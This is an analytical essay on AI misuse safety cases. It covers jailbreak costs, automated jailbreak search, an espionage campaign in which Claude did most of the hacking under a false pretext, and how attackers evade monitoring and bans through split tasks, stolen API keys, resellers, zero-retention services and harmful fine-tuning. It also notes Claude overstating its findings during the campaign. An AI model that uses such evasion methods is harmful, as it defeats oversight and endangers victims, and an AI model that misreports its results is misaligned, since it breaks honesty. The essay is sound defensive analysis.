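Apart from the ten-minute attack on an older system, these figures measure the effort needed to discover a jailbreak. Most people who use a jailbreak won't have discovered it. If 200 people copy one that took 50 hours to find, the search time works out to 15 minutes per person, and none of them needs the skill to find it.

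Copying a jailbreak can take effort. Participants in Anthropic's challenge needed three hours for the last question, even with seven answers already in hand, which suggests that a jailbreak may need adjusting for each new request. A novice might struggle with this, or might get instructions that somebody else has polished. The institute's ten minutes is an expert's time, but it shows how little time a public jailbreak can take.

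Anthropic's bounty for reporting jailbreaks discourages people from selling them cheaply and widely, even when nobody claims it. Suppose a seller offers a jailbreak to 100 strangers for $500 each. Any of them could try to make a profit by reporting it to Anthropic for up to $35,000, after which Anthropic can fix it and the other 99 copies lose their value. The seller does better with a few trusted buyers at a high price, which most novices can't pay.

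This works only if the developer pays a bounty and buyers believe they would receive it. It doesn't deter people who post jailbreaks for free, perhaps to show off, although the developer can see a public post and patch the vulnerability. A safety case that includes only the effort needed to find a jailbreak leaves out how many people will share it and how long it will keep working. Even if Anthropic's figure of 50 hours is accurate, it could be a poor guide to how much time or money the average user spends on a jailbreak.

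### When AI does the searching

Much of the work of finding a jailbreak is trial and error, in which an attacker writes a prompt, reads the response, changes something and tries again. AI can do a growing share of this, so an attacker needs less time and skill. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The main cost of such an attack is computing and requests, and it can run unattended.

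A hacking test gives some idea of how fast this kind of cost can fall. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it predicted no model released in 2026 would break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing, and the median took about 15 hours and $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. OpenAI had switched off the public version's cyber safeguards for the test, so the result doesn't show how well those safeguards work.

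That median comes to about $11 an hour. If an AI agent could do a red-teamer's 50 hours of work at that rate, a universal jailbreak would cost about $560, compared with the $26,000 that Anthropic was offering in 2025. This is only an illustration, because searching for jailbreaks may be harder to automate than breaking into a network. But an agent can be slower than a person and still be cheaper, and an attacker can run many agents at once.

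Well-guarded models may refuse to help with attacks on themselves, but attackers can get that help from other models. FAR.AI drafted test requests with an open-weight model that it had jailbroken, and used other open-weight models to rate them because the proprietary ones often refused. A weakly guarded model can therefore make a strongly guarded one easier to attack, even if it can't provide useful information about weapons.

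Developers can run the same searches before attackers do. FAR.AI argues that if cheap automated testing can find a weakness, the developer can also patch it easily. That seems right for combinations of known techniques but less certain for attacks that keep adapting after each patch. Either way, an estimate of the time or money needed to break a safeguard should include a date and a description of the attacker's tools. If Anthropic had left its classifiers unchanged since the 2025 challenge, 50 hours would probably overstate the human effort needed to beat them now.

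The AI Security Institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay dangerous capabilities becoming cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare. On that view, safeguards that are hard to break now can be useful even if the developer expects them to become easier to break.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

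Anthropic's 2025 argument relied both on jailbreaks being hard to find and on successful jailbreaks usually making the answers worse. In the public challenge, jailbroken answers that passed scored about 4.8 points per question on average, against 7.0 for a model without safeguards. Anthropic pointed out that participants moved on as soon as they passed. The scores support this, since the average was within 0.2 points of the pass mark on six of the eight questions. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded ones. Part of the gap therefore comes from participants stopping once they passed rather than from jailbreaks making the model less capable.

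The 24-person uplift trial was better evidence, but it tested a single jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would degrade the answers as much. Even so, Anthropic counted on somewhat degraded answers to further reduce the risk on days when highly effective public jailbreaks were available, which it estimated would be at most one day in every five to ten.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) reported that jailbreaks lowered benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting. The paper recommended that safety cases stop relying on such losses.

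The 2025 argument therefore loses its extra reduction in risk. On a day when a public jailbreak works, a developer should now assume that a novice can get nearly everything a strong model can offer. The AI Security Institute had already reported in 2025 that its own jailbreaks gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The remaining claim is that universal jailbreaks are hard to find and don't last long. Anthropic had measured how hard they are to find, using human attackers against earlier classifiers, but the figure of one day in five to ten was a forecast.

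## Detecting and banning attackers: the 2025 Claude espionage campaign

If a skilled team can find a universal jailbreak within hours, a developer can't rely on prevention alone. Many misuse arguments also include the claim that the developer will notice offenders, ban them and fix the weakness they used before they do serious harm. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards case depends on this claim, as does the one-month rule that Clymer and colleagues set for their imaginary developer.

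In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of a real campaign that can be used to test the claim. The attackers wanted data rather than weapons, and they probably worked for a state, a kind of attacker that the safeguards case left out. But Anthropic responded with monitoring, bans and better classifiers, which it also relies on against novices.

### What Anthropic reported

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and run software. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them.

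People chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, people made perhaps four to six key decisions per hacking campaign. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours logging in to a database, copying it and sorting the contents by intelligence value. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the result. The operators had told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security company test defences.

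Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't work out how long the group operated unnoticed, the figure a safety case most needs. The company says only that the group avoided notice long enough to launch its campaign and that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

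### What outsiders doubted

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had not given defenders a single indicator of compromise (a technical trace, such as a network address, that other organisations can search for in their own systems). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun thought AI companies were using the scare to get rules that suited them.

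Others doubted that AI had done so much of the work. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else can. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports the researcher Kevin Beaumont's view that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. It also includes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman's statement that China does not support hacking.

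Anthropic had conceded some of this, acknowledging that the group used mostly ordinary open-source tools and that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have working passwords that turned out to be useless. A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected the claim in its summary that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The right figure was thousands in total, often several per second.

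These doubts are mostly about how much the AI did alone, which matters less for a safety case than whether Anthropic noticed in time. The missing indicators matter more because, without them, outsiders could not look for victims that Anthropic had missed or find out when the break-ins began.

Anthropic has since become more open. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives indicators for many of its cases. In one, a suspected Russian espionage group reached some victims through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had independently described in July. Another case gives a partial answer to Tentler. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective once the user split the work into small pieces.

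### Noticing misuse

The claim that a developer will catch offenders in time combines four smaller claims:

- The developer notices the misuse.
- It can trace the misuse to every account that the offender uses.
- A ban keeps the offender out, instead of delaying him until he opens another account.
- The developer repairs the weakness, so that nobody else can use it.

The GTG-1002 campaign is mixed evidence for the claim that a developer will notice attackers. Anthropic detected the campaign, but only after the group had broken into several organisations and taken data. Detection may have protected some of the other 25 or so targets, or the group may have failed to get into them anyway.

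Detecting attackers is difficult partly because the best monitoring is slow. Anthropic uses classifiers that block requests immediately and offline monitors that review conversations afterwards. The offline monitors are more accurate because they can use more computing and take longer, but they can't step in straight away, and they can only review data that Anthropic keeps. Some customers have agreements that Anthropic won't retain their conversations. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, a platform serving virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable used a no-retention service to hide its content. Anthropic discovered the platform after a classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily.

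Some misuse also can't be detected from any single conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Within each conversation, Claude's task looked like ordinary role-play. Anthropic learned of other cases from outsiders. A tip from All Eyes On Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya.

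The number of bans doesn't show how good detection is, because nobody can count the offenders who escaped notice. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse, but that would be a high catch rate if there were 900 offenders and a low one if there were 50,000. A developer can, however, measure how often its monitors catch people whose attacks it already knows about, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it would test its monitors this way on bug-bounty participants. The resulting catch rate would be better evidence than any number of bans, although bounty hunters may behave differently from real attackers.

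### Sixty days and one day

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer's monitors have a 5% chance of catching an attacker on each day he is active. If the days are independent, he has a 95% chance of escaping notice for one day but only about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of escaping notice for 60 days. The monitors are therefore a strong safeguard against a novice who needs two months of help with a weapon, but nearly useless against somebody who needs an afternoon.

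Even the novice gets some help before he is caught. If he plans to work for 60 days, he gets about 19 days of help on average, and he has a 21% chance of reaching day 30 unnoticed. A developer that claims to catch 95% of such people should also say how much they learn before they are caught.

The calculation assumes that an attacker who goes undetected one day is as likely as any other to be caught the next, but a method that evades the monitors once will probably evade them again. Suppose that half of all attackers use methods the monitors can't detect, and that the monitors have a 10% chance per day of catching each of the others. The average chance of detection on the first day is still 5%, but the chance that an attacker escapes for 60 days is now about 50%, eleven times as high as in the original calculation.

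An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. If monitors look for patterns, an account that does a tenth of the work may be much less than a tenth as likely to attract attention. If the daily chance of detection falls from 5% to 0.05% per account, an attacker with ten accounts has a 74% chance of getting through 60 days without losing any of them (0.9995^600). An attacker who loses one still has nine, unless investigators connect the accounts.

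Real attackers have spread their work across accounts, sessions, or tasks. Anthropic describes a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and weapons developers who divided their work among many sessions to hide its purpose. GTG-1002 also gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

Users who spread their work across several providers hide even more, because each developer sees only its own share. The dating-app studio used Claude to write the conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies for hired staff, and a third model to produce pictures. A Chinese researcher developing software to suppress air defences used Claude alongside a model on his own network, where no AI company monitors it. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform for virologists automatically sent it to a competitor's model, so the competitor may have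 seen only the worst requests and Anthropic only the harmless ones.

Spreading the work can also help investigators, because accounts that share equipment or habits can expose one another. Anthropic linked about 70 fake news sites to one account through their shared infrastructure. It also traced another account's operators to internet connections used by a network of accounts it had already banned. Sharing information can partly close the gap between providers, as OpenAI's tip about Kenya shows. Anthropic says it passed its findings on the dating apps to the other AI companies involved, and that Google published a tracker in 2026 of large-scale attempts to copy models' abilities. How much this helps depends on how quickly companies share information, and none of these cases shows them sharing it before the harm occurs.

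### Whose account it is

To ban an attacker, a developer has to know which accounts he uses, which is hard when they belong to somebody else. Software that uses a model sends an API key, a secret code that lets the developer identify which customer to bill. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations in spring 2026. He rotated among the keys so that his traffic blended in with their owners', and he got into at least 14 of his 42 targets. An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks.

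When Anthropic shuts off a stolen API key, an innocent customer loses access and the thief moves on to the next key. Monitoring may still work, since requests to scan government networks should look odd coming from an accounting firm's key. But the developer has to judge a mixture of honest and malicious requests, and it can't deter the thief by punishing the account.

Resellers, who buy access to a model and sell it on, cause the opposite problem, because one account hides many people. Anthropic investigated one reseller that had served more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. If Anthropic bans a reseller's account, every customer loses that route to the model, but Anthropic may never learn who most of them were. When a safety case assumes a 5% daily chance of catching "an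 attacker", that figure is the chance of catching an account.

### Coming back after a ban

In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the virologists' platform and worked with partners to take down the networks carrying the platform's traffic. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, he was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, and his customers were still reaching Claude through other companies.

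Larger operations prepare for bans. Anthropic says the Chinese technology company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for its own models, and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned those accounts.

Suppose again that monitors catch an attacker after 20 days on average, and that he needs three days to return. He then loses three days in every 23, or 13% of his time. Even though the monitors catch him every time, a 60-day project takes only about a week longer. If he needs three weeks to get a new account, he loses more than half of his time, which is why developers are interested in checking identities at sign-up.

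Banning an attacker doesn't necessarily undo his progress. GTG-1002 had Claude keep detailed records of each intrusion, which made it easy to resume after an interruption. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed over its access to the victims' systems to other teams, who could carry on without Claude. In another case, a consultant in Mali used Claude to write a national surveillance system that runs on local computers with a different model, so Anthropic's ban had no effect on the finished system.

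Bans and blocks push some attackers towards weaker models. A researcher who wanted to study how bird flu adapts to mammals worked with Claude for several weeks, but only on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers guarding stronger models block such work. Anthropic estimates these models gave mainly clerical help. A developer could reasonably count this shift to weaker models as a benefit in a safety case if its older models are weak and no rival offers a strong model with weak safeguards.

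### How fast Anthropic can repair a weakness

Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers to stop a new jailbreak within 1 to 10 days, but that an attack that reveals a fundamental weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

The quick repairs use a technique from *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues. A language model writes many variations on a reported jailbreak, and the developer trains the classifier to block them. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming, training a classifier on variations of the older half and testing it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days more.

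If an attacker picked prompts at random from the later half, he would need about six tries for a 50% chance of success against the old classifier and about 130 against the new one. Repairing a classifier can also make detection easier, because the extra tries give monitors more chances to notice the attacker.

However, the test is easier for the defence than real use would be, because the people who wrote the later prompts had never seen the new classifier and could not adapt to it. Anthropic acknowledges that the technique helps less against attacks that differ from the ones in training. The classifier also wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expects that more training on harmless biology would reduce these errors.

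Retraining works best when an attack leaves a recognisable pattern in the text. The weakness GTG-1002 exploited was harder to repair, since an honest security tester might send many of the same requests. Anthropic banned the group and says that it built the attack pattern into its safeguards, but ten months later it reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. That is partly because anyone can now download software that does much of the coordination.

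### When harm is faster than the response

Some attack steps that used to take days or weeks now take AI agents hours. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* lists several of the fastest cases. The table compares these cases and the GTG-1002 database theft with Anthropic's response times.

| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| GTG-1002 copies and sorts a victim's database | 2–6 hours |
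| A criminal goes from one stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| Criminals collect more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations | About 34 hours |
| Anthropic trains and evaluates a new classifier | Under 3 hours, sometimes plus days to deploy it |
| Anthropic makes an ordinary repair | Often 1–10 days |
| Anthropic investigates GTG-1002 | 10 days |
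| Anthropic develops a new kind of defence | Weeks to months |
| A non-expert makes and uses a biological weapon | Weeks to months, by Anthropic's estimate |

In the hacking cases, a response that takes days can protect later victims but not the current one. A safety case could count this as a benefit. If a group plans to attack 30 organisations and the developer stops it after ten, 20 escape. But the developer would then be claiming that it limits the number of victims, which is weaker than claiming that it prevents serious harm. It would also have to estimate how much harm one break-in can do.

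Defenders would have much more time to respond to an attempt to build a biological weapon, at least if Anthropic is right that a non-expert needs sustained help. An ordinary repair would arrive early in a project of several months. But if the weakness were fundamental, developing a new defence could take as long as the attacker's whole project.

Anthropic has set itself a deadline much like the one-month rule. If it learns of a change that could seriously weaken its safety argument, the executive responsible for its policy must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic doesn't say what that action would be. The report lists possible responses, such as extra classifiers and larger bounties, as illustrations, not commitments, and none of them involves restricting or withdrawing the model.

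## Verified customers and tiered access to cyber-capable models

A classifier that sees only a request to find a way into a server can't distinguish a security consultant from a group like GTG-1002 posing as one, so it must allow or block both. Some developers have therefore begun to verify who their customers are and offer tiered access, which gives vetted customers a model with fewer restrictions than the public version.

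### From a pilot to Daybreak

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot that OpenAI launched in February 2026. When OpenAI extended the scheme to a later model, GPT-5.5, it relaxed its classifiers for vetted defenders who analyse malware or check that a patch works, but kept blocking credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. The programme is now called Daybreak.

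In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, in an unreleased model. Earlier models had reached only "High". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed the rating on 3 September. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument about hacking, so its case for releasing Astra depended on safeguards. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that at launch the model would review code for security but not create exploits.

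By late November, OpenAI offered three levels of access:

| | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can have it** | Anyone | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved businesses, with few exceptions |
| **Intended work** | Secure coding, code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research |
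| **GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol** | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| **GPT-5.6 Cyber** | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| **GPT-6 Cyber** | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

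Blue mainly relaxes the separate programs that screen requests, while the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. Red adds models that OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the difference on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests for the public and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%.

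Blue makes a much bigger difference on more common tasks. According to the Astra system card, Blue access raises the share of requested proof-of-concept exploits (demonstrations that a flaw is usable) that GPT-5.6 Sol will write, from 5% to 90%. For red-team tasks, the share rises from 8% to 66%. Blue is the tier that individuals can join, so a stolen Blue account would be useful to an attacker.

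The card gives similar figures for Astra with Blue, but in mid-November OpenAI was still working to bring that system to most Blue customers. OpenAI had therefore deployed a different system from the one it evaluated, though this time the deployed one was stricter.

### Getting in and losing access

Individuals must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They must also pass a government ID check and the "know your customer" checks familiar from banking, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must protect the account with a physical security key whose secret nobody can copy to another device. OpenAI set a 1 September deadline for the key, then gave existing members until 1 October.

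OpenAI reviews organisations separately and may ask about their security work and what they want the model for. It considers the applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator must still enable the reduced refusals for particular staff or projects.

A member who removes the security key can lose approval and return to the public version. To regain access, they must repeat the identity check and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed. Support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Instead of banning an account it considers higher risk, OpenAI can put it on a stricter setting, under which the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence.

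### What tiered access adds to a safety case

Tiered access would add a branch to a claim tree like the one by Clymer and colleagues. The developer now has to show that vetted customers do not push the risk above the threshold either, which depends on four claims:

- The check identifies the right person.
- That person's intentions are good and stay good.
- Nobody steals, lends or resells the access.
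- The developer still guards the vetted tier.

A developer can't assume that every customer in a large programme will stay honest and keep control of their account. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If there are 5,000 members, and one in 1,000 turns malicious or loses control of the account each year (an invented rate), the developer should expect five such accounts a year, with a chance of over 99% of at least one. If monitoring stops four out of five before they do damage, one attacker a year still gets through on average.

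The relevant count is of people with access, not approved customers. Fifty companies with 100 users each amount to 5,000 people, and the developer may never have checked most of them itself.

### A verified name, an unverified purpose

Banks have checked identities for decades and still have trouble with money mules, people who open an account with their own documents and let a criminal use it. A criminal could likewise pay a qualified consultant to join Daybreak. Someone with a career to lose might refuse, since OpenAI would know whom to report. Being reported is less of a threat to a state's hackers, whose government can issue real documents in an invented name.

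On a help page from November, OpenAI says it corrected a technical issue in its own verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone unsuitable got in, but it probably wouldn't have removed access if it still trusted the approvals. The episode is evidence against the claim about identity, but also evidence that OpenAI can withdraw access when it finds a problem.

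A stricter check also shuts out more honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 20 are malicious, and the check rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones (invented figures again). It stops 18 attackers and lets two in, but turns away 499 honest applicants.

A customer's intentions are harder to check than their identity. OpenAI requires customers to work only on systems that they own or have permission to test, and makes them responsible for staying within that scope. It has also trained its newest cyber model to respect the scope, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the model avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for its predecessor. This protects third parties from a model that goes beyond the scope,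 but it does little about a dishonest customer, because the customer sets the scope. If a customer falsely lists a hospital's network as their own, a model that stays perfectly within the scope will still attack the hospital.

A developer could ask for proof of permission before the model acts on a target. A company testing its own website might provide this easily, but a consultant with dozens of clients would have to produce a document for each one, and the developer would then have to deal with forged permission letters.

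### Stolen and shared access

Physical security keys are a good defence against phishing, in which an attacker tricks somebody into giving away a password. They protect the sign-in, but not a computer that an intruder already controls. They also do less for software that connects with an API key, and the French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys for a month. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from network addresses it has approved in advance, so a thief would also need access to the customer's network. OpenAI's instructions don't list this requirement for the other models.

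Anthropic suffered the best-known leak of privileged access. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of companies and non-profits because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that a worker at an Anthropic contractor used that position to reach the model and then let others in. The unauthorized users had worked out where Anthropic hosted the model, partly from information that someone else had stolen from a recruitment company.

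Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign of any effect on its internal systems, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*. The outlet also cites a Bloomberg report that the group had been using Mythos since the day it was announced, about two weeks earlier. A source told Bloomberg that the members wanted to experiment, not to do harm.

The group reportedly stuck to simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. A monitor that looks for harmful requests would have found nothing. To catch such people, a developer has to check that it approved each user, whatever the user is doing. Anthropic's short customer list also did not limit how many people could reach the model through its suppliers.

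Access can also spread through resale. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak or build it into services for outsiders, but it also runs a partner programme in which approved security companies build OpenAI's models into products for their own customers. This makes sense because many small businesses buy their security from such companies. For access through a partner, a safety case would have to cover both OpenAI's checks on the partner and the partner's checks on its customers.

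Stronger public safeguards make a stolen account with fewer restrictions more useful to attackers. Such an account saves a skilled team only six hours if they can break the public version in that time, as the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5, but it would save them six months if the public version took six months to break. A developer that strengthens only the public tier therefore gives attackers more reason to target its trusted customers.

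### What still guards the vetted tier

OpenAI's threat model for Astra explicitly includes compromised trusted identities, so the company doesn't assume that its checks always work. If an attacker gets a Blue account, the model's own refusals still limit what he can do. They offer much less protection in Red. In one example that OpenAI uses to advertise GPT-5.6 Cyber, a user requests a program that reads a browser's saved login data on a Mac without the usual permission prompts. The public version and Blue both refused. Both an authorised tester and a thief might have a use for such a program.

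Red therefore depends mostly on monitoring. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber check in more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, and added extra monitoring for rule-breaking. Astra has a monitor that follows the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. But that monitor looks for agents that go beyond what their users want, so stopping a user who wants an attack is left to separate misuse monitors.

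Many security companies don't want anyone to monitor their requests, because these may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in a client's network. Some pay for zero data retention, which the virologists' platform used to hide its content. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero retention with automated monitoring (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). OpenAI asks GPT-6 Cyber customers with zero retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

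Automated monitoring of this kind could stop an obviously bad request immediately. It is less clear how it would catch an attack spread over many sessions if nobody can review old conversations.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's current arrangement is simpler than OpenAI's. As with version 5, it released one model as two products with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1. This helps a safety case in one respect, because a single capability assessment covers both products and only the argument about safeguards has to differ.

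A specially trained model needs its own assessment. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Cyber before launch and rated it High, like the model it came from, but postponed publishing a system card. GPT-6 Cyber was rated Critical, the same as Astra, but the rating was too coarse to show the difference between them. On one test of remote exploits, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue refused them all.

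Anthropic had tried something similar in biology, exempting some vetted customers from its classifiers under its 2025 safeguards case. A vaccine researcher may ask the same questions as a weapon-maker, just as a security tester may ask the same questions as an attacker. But outside vendors had also vetted the people on Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms, often without screening for biological weapons threats, so a safety case that mentions "vetted users" should specify what the vetting screened for.

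### Arming defenders

OpenAI argues that attackers will soon use AI to run hacking campaigns autonomously and that defenders have little time to prepare. Strict safeguards hinder that preparation. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Refusals to write exploits matter because a company with 500 reported flaws, for example, needs to test which ones an intruder could use.

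There is some evidence that the tools help. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. The model also wrote working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most servers, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the software's owners had patched everything, but ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes.

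Tiers also make it easier to keep the public version strict. With only one version, every refusal that annoys an honest tester is a reason to loosen the safeguards for everybody. If that tester can use a less restricted version, the developer can block more in the public one. This seems to me the strongest argument for tiers in a safety case, because it lowers the risk from the public without relying on vetted customers to be trustworthy.

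### Who is left out

OpenAI turns away some people who aren't suspicious. Individuals cannot apply for Red, however skilled they are, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. An independent researcher in an unsupported country may defend the same software as a large American company but get far less help. Judging applicants by what they can do for the wider ecosystem also favours those who are already well known. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for people who protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, but the money doesn't help defenders who can't pass the check.

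According to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch, some researchers complain that Blue's limits put even approved members at a disadvantage, while attackers use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. How much this matters depends on how far those models lag behind Astra. If the gap is small, the restrictions mostly slow down honest people. If it is large, attackers with open-weight models are in a weaker position than the public version's refusals make it seem, and the restrictions give defenders time.

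Verification also reduces privacy. Members hand over identity documents, and their employers' most sensitive work passes through a system that monitors for misuse. A developer that kept all of this would hold a list of the world's security researchers and the flaws they were investigating, which a state might want more than access to the model. Zero data retention would leave much less for a state to obtain, but it would also remove the records investigators need to find a customer who had started misusing the model.

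## Customers who fine-tune a closed model for harm

OpenAI gives Daybreak Red customers a model it has trained to refuse less, but a customer with access to fine-tuning may be able to make one without asking OpenAI. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on the customer's own examples. An insurer, for instance, might supply 500 claim letters, each with a summary written by its staff, to get a model that summarises in the house style. An attacker can use the same service to train a model to stop refusing.

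### Training without handing over the weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, but customers can still fine-tune the model (Stanford HAI policy brief, 2024). The customer uploads a file of requests and ideal answers, the provider trains the model on its own servers, and the customer then sends requests to a private version of it.

The provider doesn't need to store a whole new model for each customer. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* (May 2026) names the usual shortcut, low-rank adaptation. The provider leaves a large table of weights W unchanged, trains two thin tables A and B, and runs the model with W + AB. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B together hold 64,000, or 0.4% as many.

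Because the tuned model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can monitor it, filter its answers and withdraw it.

### What ten examples can undo

A red team's results describe the model it attacked, and a customer who fine-tunes that model ends up running a different one. With the infusion pump, the worry was that the manufacturer would make "small" changes, but here the customer makes the change, possibly to break the safeguards.

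Stanford HAI described two experiments in which fine-tuning weakened models' safeguards. In the first, researchers fine-tuned two models on openly harmful examples, and ten examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in both. The training cost $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The models then complied with many kinds of harmful request not covered in the training, so the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed the refusals rather than taught new behaviour. In the second, training on 10 to 100 examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful, and that moderation tools did not flag, also produced a jailbroken model. An honest customer could plausibly weaken some of the same safeguards by accident.

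These results are from January 2024 or earlier, so current prices may differ. Microsoft and OpenAI both require at least ten examples, but Microsoft still tells customers that this number "isn't enough to noticeably influence model responses". That may be true when teaching a model a new task, but ten examples may still be enough to weaken its refusals.

A successful fine-tune gives an attacker the equivalent of a private universal jailbreak. It produces no jailbreak prompt to share, so the developer can't learn about the weakness from a public post.

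Anthropic's 2025 deployment standard requires red-teaming tests. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that these tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if the developer releases the weights or lets untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation, because fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to remove.

The caveat covers only "unmoderated" fine-tuning by "untrusted" customers, so a developer could still offer moderated fine-tuning to anyone, or unmoderated fine-tuning to trusted customers. For trusted customers, the standard calls for other controls that give equivalent assurance, such as vetting, monitoring and logs. For everyone else, the argument depends on how good the moderation is.

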